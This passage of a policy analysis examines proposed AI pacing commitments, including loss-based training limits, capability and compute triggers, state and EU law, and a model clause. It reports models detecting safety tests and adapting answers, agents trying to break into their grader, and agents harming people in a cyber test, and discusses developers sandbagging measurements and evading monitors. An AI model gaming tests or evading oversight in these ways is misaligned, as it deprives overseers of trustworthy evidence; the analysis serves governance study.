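The limit would bind two years earlier without anyone having to notice the acceleration, argue about its cause or call a meeting. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, countries make new pledges every five years however quickly the climate changes. But the earlier limit would also leave the people who have to reach the milestone only four months to invent a better way of monitoring AI, instead of more than two years. A limit that looked generous when developers signed it could soon become a long halt.

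The four-month estimate is uncertain. The steep line is based on less than one year of models, all from one company, and on test text taken from OpenAI's own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, has suggested that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. If the true recent rate were half as fast, the limit would bind in about eight months, still far sooner than the earlier trend implied.

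Once developers reached the limit, they would have to stay there until they met the milestone. Inaction would therefore keep the restriction in place, just as inaction brought back the sanctions on Iran. The weak point is judging whether the milestone has been met, and Pachocki did not say who would do it. A company that wanted to continue could call almost any new monitoring tool a successor to the old one, much as OpenAI could once have declared AGI.

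### Different tokens, different numbers

Loss per token is harder to compare between developers than between one company's models, because companies split text into tokens differently. If two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each might have a total loss of 900. But if one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

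Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes that difference, but the result still depends on the test text, since a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that companies measure loss on their own data, and that Kaplan warns that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared. Even OpenAI's own curve may contain a break, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

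Testing every company on the same text looks like the easiest problem to solve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a single set of test text for all companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project, 2026). It would have to keep the text secret, because a company that knew the contents could train a model to predict those passages badly and so stay within the limit.

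### The progress that loss misses

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and further training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Faisal reports the figures.

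| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's level would not have affected most of the progress in that period.

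Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. Results were similar for web text and code, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve reflects only a growing emphasis on programming.

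On these figures, a limit on loss would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies. The effect could easily be smaller, because a company at the limit would put all its effort into whatever it could still improve, while the developers in his sample were also free to improve their pretraining.

Pachocki named this gap himself, and Larsen and colleagues consider it the most serious of the four drawbacks he listed. They find it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that does research better than any human. Such a system could probably build still more capable ones without breaching the limit. But they treat this as a reason to add other limits later rather than to reject this one.

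### How to look worse than you are

In the Soviet factories that Weitzman modelled, managers held back output to keep their targets low. A limit on loss would similarly tempt AI developers to make their models look worse at predicting text. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, someone could build a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its loss would be infinite.

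An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version is easy to imagine. Suppose one kind of token makes up 1 per cent of the test text, and a company trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million. Each then adds 13.8 to the total loss instead of, say, 0.7, which raises the average loss by about 0.13. At the recent rate of progress, that would hide ten months of improvement.

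Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. A company might have good technical reasons to split text in a new way, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once. Either change could raise the model's measured loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technically skilled auditors who can read a company's training methods and data, and who can briefly retrain a model to bring out any hidden abilities. They expect auditors would catch the worst abuses and developers could amend the standard as problems appeared.

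### Riskier training and stored-up progress

Limiting one way of improving models makes the others more attractive. Kaplan's reply raised the possibility that companies would get around a limit by training smaller models and relying more on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning brings its own alignment problems. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to break into their grader, and stronger training on scores might produce more such behaviour. If so, a limit meant to allow more time for safety work could lead to models that are harder to make safe.

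Companies could also use the time to find better pretraining methods without applying them. If a company's methods kept improving at the recent rate for six months while it respected the limit, it could afterwards cut its model's loss by 0.078 in a single step. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. It makes the end of a pause dangerous because capabilities could jump suddenly. The longer the promise lasts, the more a company could gain by breaking it. Somebody could also steal the unused methods.

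They reply that nearly every way of slowing AI has this drawback. A company that moves its computers from capability research to safety research can move them back, and one that delays a release builds up a stock of unreleased models. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the later acceleration does more damage than the extra time prevents. To shrink the overhang, they would also restrict progress in pretraining methods. They would support Pachocki's limit even as it stands if there were a reasonable outside judge, though they rate it below other pacing proposals.

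Kaplan would use several measures instead of one. Faisal lists a capability score taken after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the results. Several measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but developers would take longer to agree on the thresholds, and a company that wanted to continue would have more numbers to dispute.

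### What slowing down costs a company

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay halves the lead. Some of Anthropic's planned launches have already been delayed. With the delay, Anthropic promised to slow self-improvement. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

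The length of Anthropic's wait is also evidence of pressure. Amodei recommends that all companies wait 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day wait for his own, a gap that The Straits Times attributes partly to the need to satisfy investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the announcement, at $83 each, and the price had since dipped below that. In early trading on the day itself, it was up about 8 per cent, at $98.85. One morning's trading proves little, since shares move for many reasons, but investors did not panic. They may have approved of the caution, or judged that a six-week delay and a two-week wait would hardly affect the company's profits.

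Competition has also pushed companies to disclose more. OpenAI published its loss figures even though they gave rivals a clearer view of its progress, which Pachocki wrote had made the company hesitate. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, saying he was "responding in kind". Amodei calls this sort of imitation a "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it.

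The exchange of curves is a real example of such a race, but a rival gives up fairly little by publishing a graph and would give up much more by copying a 60-day wait. Amodei also accepts that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those safety practices badly inadequate.

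Other critics think the voluntary steps are too small to matter. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was suggesting slowing to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

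Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that American companies could slow down enough even if they all acted together. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

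## Which triggers could work for frontier developers, and what would enforce them

Anthropic itself decides when its 14-day wait begins, and Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether his milestones had been reached. A firmer promise would need a condition that outsiders can check, and someone outside the company who can act if it doesn't respond as promised. Developers have at least seven conditions to choose from.

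| Trigger | Who can measure it | When it warns | Easiest way around it | Used or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, its cloud provider or an inspector with chip records | Before training starts | Get more ability out of less computing | EU AI Act, California and New York laws |
| Capability tests | The developer or outside evaluators | During or after training | Test the model badly | Most safety frameworks |
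| Share of AI research done by AI | Somebody inside the company | Perhaps months before full automation | Keep a person nominally in charge | Anthropic publishes a figure |
| Safety incidents | The developer, and sometimes the victims | After something has gone wrong | Look less hard | Reporting duties in state laws |
| A rival's release | Anyone | After the rival has finished its model | Choose a convenient rival | OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies |
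| Lead over rivals | A body with access to several companies | Continuously | Hide the best model | Anthropic's policy |
| Revenue or market share | Accountants | Late, if the company uses the model only internally | Split the company or delay sales | California's $500 million line, the EU's user count |

### Compute warns early but measures the wrong thing

A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts. Engineers usually multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

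6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's 10²⁶. An inspector could check the figure against chip records and cloud bills, and a rule could require safeguards before training starts.

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations takes only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is far below the Californian threshold and barely above the European one. Lowering the threshold each year would fix this, but would also bring in companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Compute therefore works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which safeguards they need.

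### Tests that models recognise

Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger itself, but evaluators are struggling to keep up with the models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of the software tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a clause had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*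 describes as near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work required judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Judgement matters for any trigger about automated research, because researchers have to decide what to study next. But people have to grade such work, and the grading is slow and open to dispute. Even tasks with clear answers are expensive, because timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled labour.

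The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. A clause that tightened commitments at every tenfold increase would treat these jumps as equal.

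*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that plausible errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, an error that large could trigger a clause nearly five months too early or too late. Estimates of the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A trigger based on the rate of progress might therefore be more reliable than one based on a number of hours, though it could miss a model that is already dangerous if progress is steady.

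A developer can also influence the score. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models of the time, so getting one or two more right noticeably raised a model's horizon. A company could train on similar tasks to raise its score, or leave them out of training to stay below a safety threshold.

Models may distort test results even when their developers do not. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. A model that detects a test does not necessarily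 behave differently, but the possibility that it did makes reassuring results weaker evidence.

One answer is to change the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the company has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. This leads to more false alarms. Let p be the chance that the model has really crossed the threshold, C the cost of responding needlessly and M the cost of failing to respond. Responding is worthwhile if pM > (1 − p)C, or

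p > C/(C + M).

If missing a danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should respond once the chance of danger reaches 25 per cent. If it is 19 times as bad, a 5 per cent chance is enough.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own work: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public and outside evaluators use them to track developers. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

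The share of a developer's research led by AI may be the earliest warning of runaway self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost automated it by the end of that year. If that is right, a trigger that takes effect when AI leads half the research might give about six months' notice. But the figure depends heavily on what counts as leading. A company could keep it low by having an employee approve decisions they barely read, or raise it to impress investors.

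The obvious alternatives also have problems. One claim in April 2026 was that Claude Mythos had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a guess of about 1.55 times. Time saved per task is hard to interpret when developers run several agents at once, as METR noted in February. Counting code is a worse measure, as a discussion of a model by Thomas Kwa of METR shows. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and AI could not speed up that work, their useful output could at most double even if coding took no time. They might still write far more code, because it would take so little effort.

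Measurements from inside companies can also correct forecasts from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI can reliably complete at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than a test, which is a good reason to base the trigger on what happens in the company, provided that somebody independent can see the records.

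Anthropic's other two measurements have attracted less attention but may be at least as useful. Computing logs are harder to misrepresent than a judgement about who led a project. AI doing more of the research while oversight fails to improve would be a fairly direct sign that people are becoming less able to follow that research.

### Incidents, rivals and revenue

An incident is the easiest trigger to justify to the public, but it fires later than any other. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and listed three changes it would make before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designed the tests. AISI had made these changes and resumed most of its work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous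 capabilities* (2026). The list gave the pause a clear end, whereas Anthropic's delayed training run has none. But AISI wrote the conditions after the incident, and as a government institute it has no competitors that could take its customers. An incident trigger also gives a company an incentive not to investigate possible incidents.

As a trigger, a rival's release is public and dated, but it reveals little about the stronger models that companies keep for their own use. It can help good safeguards spread, since one company's release shows the others what is feasible. Measuring the lead between companies requires confidential data from all of them, which looks possible to get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator with similar access could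 tell a company whether it was ahead without revealing anything else about its rivals.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, for the reasons that applied to OpenAI's profit test, but a sensible measure of who can afford to comply. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a developer can't get below it by splitting up the company. The EU AI Act lists market reach among the signs of a high-impact model, and presumes a model has that reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

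### What the laws can enforce

California, New York and the EU have made parts of these promises enforceable.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risk; the Code shows one way to comply |
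| Changing the framework | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days of a material change | Much the same | Keep a changelog and send updates to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Review | The state technology department recommends new definitions each year from 2027 | A new office in the financial regulator reports each year | The Commission can change the compute threshold; developers review frameworks at least yearly |

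SB 53 gives self-tightening clauses an outside enforcer, which they have mostly lacked. If a large developer's framework requires a delay and the developer goes ahead anyway, the state attorney general can sue. The developer can still avoid this fairly easily by changing the framework first. It would have to explain the change publicly within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

Whether the state can enforce a promise also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law. The better-known Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, remains a separate document that may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise wrote a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies should put the clauses they mean to keep in the document that the state can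 enforce.

The EU's penalties are much heavier. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The European Commission can also change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law, to take account of better algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and national governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This is quicker than amending an Act, but the Commission could raise the threshold as well as lower it.

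Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that their model has not reached. OpenAI already has the problem this rule addresses. The highest cyber tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is almost the same as the "Critical" threshold that Astra met in September. Unless OpenAI adds another tier, a far more dangerous hacking model would trigger nothing new, just as the Swiss levy could not rise past its ceiling. Signing the Code is voluntary, though, and Meta refused.

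### Evaluators who can look but not stop

Outside evaluators solve part of the measurement problem, but what they can see and publish varies. METR stated that companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its pilot report noted otherwise. About six months later, METR had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic's acceleration. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access may also hesitate to challenge it.

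Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body in September. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that most American stockbrokers must belong to and that can fine or expel them. A standards body for AI would need comparable power, because it could only advise a company that could leave without losing anything.

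House members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backed the bill in September, when it was still a proposal, as was the broader federal law that Amodei outlined in November. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks and a duty to fix the problems. In the banking case, regulators had such duties and applied them, but the trigger came too late. So both a duty to act and a good measurement are necessary.

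### Three premises in favour

The case for self-tightening clauses starts from Karnofsky's point that a promise is easy to make early, while the danger seems remote. This was truer in 2023 than it is now. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a trigger set at half is close enough for the company to estimate what it would lose. The point still holds for more distant dangers, but a company is also most likely to withdraw a promise that was easy to make.

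The second premise is that a clause acts faster than legislation. California will review its definitions once a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, the tasks that models can complete become eight times as long between reviews. Even the EU's shortcut takes several months. A clause could require a response within two weeks, because the debate would already have taken place. Speed is probably the best reason to have such clauses, and it does not depend on companies being unusually virtuous.

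Supporters also expect these clauses to reassure rivals. If each company knows that the others will slow down at the same point, none has to rush for fear of being the only one to stop. This works only if rivals can see whether the trigger has been met. At present they mostly can't, so the reassurance depends on evaluators working inside several companies at once. A clause that only the company that wrote it can check may still help that company's reputation.

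Together, these premises support adopting a clause only if an independent party does the measuring and the developer cannot quickly withdraw. Otherwise, the clause may do harm by making lawmakers think the problem is being handled.

### Five objections

A clause may lock in the wrong measure, such as the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models outgrew. A fixed review date can limit this problem if the old measure still applies until the parties agree on a better one. Otherwise, a company could escape the clause by prolonging the argument over a new measure.

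Clauses that tighten as capability rises also reward companies for hiding it, much as factory managers held back output when producing more would raise their future targets (the ratchet effect). Competition discourages this somewhat, because a company that hides its best model from customers loses sales, but it offers no protection when the company uses a model only for research. Evaluators would therefore need to see internal models, and the clause should treat missing evidence as a reason to respond.

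Companies may also promise less if they know they cannot back out, as students did in the ratchet experiments. A sensible solution is to make the first response small and let companies suspend the commitment briefly, with a penalty. A modest promise that stays in place is worth more than an ambitious one that the company rewrites when the trigger gets close, although the modest promise may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

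The hardest objection is that these clauses help careless rivals, which was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its unconditional promise. A leading company can delay for a few months without losing its lead. If a rival goes years without making the same commitment, only a law or an agreement between governments would solve the problem.

Antitrust law creates a different difficulty, because rivals that agree to limit training may be agreeing to restrict output, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A company that binds itself alone runs much less risk, as do companies that agree on how to measure danger but each decide what to do about it. Developers that want a common limit on training would be wise to get a law passed first.

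The first three of the five are mainly drafting problems, but the other two limit what any company can achieve on its own, however well it drafts its commitments.

### A model clause

Anthropic's three September measurements could form the main parts of a clause. AI's share of the research would trigger it, the developer would then cut computing power, and better oversight would end the cut. The numbers below are illustrative.

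| Part | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The evaluator sees at least a 25 per cent chance that AI led more than half of the developer's AI research in the last quarter. A person leads a project only if they choose its main experiments and can explain why. |
| Measurer | A standards body appoints an outside evaluator and pays it from a levy on all members. The evaluator has the access of an employee and may always publish its finding, even if the company withholds the evidence. |
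| Response | The developer cuts the computing power it uses for capability research by 20 per cent. The cut grows by 10 points each quarter if developers with at least 60 per cent of the industry's frontier computing power have accepted the clause. It ends when the developer's monitors catch 95 per cent of the violations that the evaluator plants. |
| Deadline | The evaluator reports within 30 days of the quarter's end. The developer makes the first cut within 14 days of the report. An appeal does not delay it. |
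| Override | The standards body may suspend the cut once a year, for up to 60 days, and publishes its reasons. The developer pays into a public safety fund for each day. Changes that weaken the clause take effect after 12 months. |

The developer would put the clause in its SB 53 framework and also in a contract with the standards body, which would give that body the right to object if the company rewrote the framework. The penalty would go to a public fund so that the body enforcing the clause, unlike Enel's bondholders, would not profit from a breach. The first cut would be small because Congress cancelled or softened most of its own large cuts. The company would not control the override.

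### The clause in three situations

Suppose first that the evaluator puts AI's share of the research at 58 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 53 to 63. Nobody can seriously dispute that the threshold has been crossed. A developer that had used 60 per cent of its computing power for capability research must reduce that to 48 per cent within two weeks, but may use the other 12 points for safety work or to serve customers. If its monitors catch only 80 per cent of the planted violations, improving the monitors is its quickest way to end the cut, so the clause rewards the work needed to reduce the danger. The company might still want to override the cut, but it would have to persuade the standards body publicly and pay for the override.

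In the second case the evaluator's estimate is 48 per cent, with a range of 40 to 56, and the company's is 42. If the errors follow a bell curve, the evaluator sees about a 31 per cent chance that the true share is above half, which is enough to trigger the clause. The company appeals to a panel of experts, who side with it 45 days after the cut began. By then the false alarm has lost it a fifth of its computing for capability research over 45 days, or nine days' worth, an annoying but manageable loss.

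Withholding data would not have helped the company. If the evaluator knew less and its range widened to between 30 and 66 per cent, the estimated chance of crossing the threshold would rise to about 41 per cent. Withholding data raises that chance only while the central estimate is below the threshold, but that is when a company has most reason to be secretive. The definition of leading a project is the weak point, because the evaluator would have to interview researchers and read their records, and two honest evaluators could still reach different figures.

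In the third situation, a rival refuses to join. Suppose the developers that have accepted the clause hold 55 per cent of frontier computing power. They must still make the first cut, but no further cuts. If another company with 10 per cent joins, the total reaches 65 per cent and the further cuts begin, so the rival alone cannot block them.

A signatory whose progress slowed by the full 20 per cent would lose about 18 days to the holdout each quarter, so a three-month lead would be gone after about five quarters. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since progress does not depend on computing power alone. A signatory with no lead would be more than two months behind after a year, and might well give notice that it would weaken the clause. The 12-month delay would give Congress time to bind the holdout too, or governments time to negotiate if the holdout were Chinese. If they did nothing,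 the clause would probably not last.
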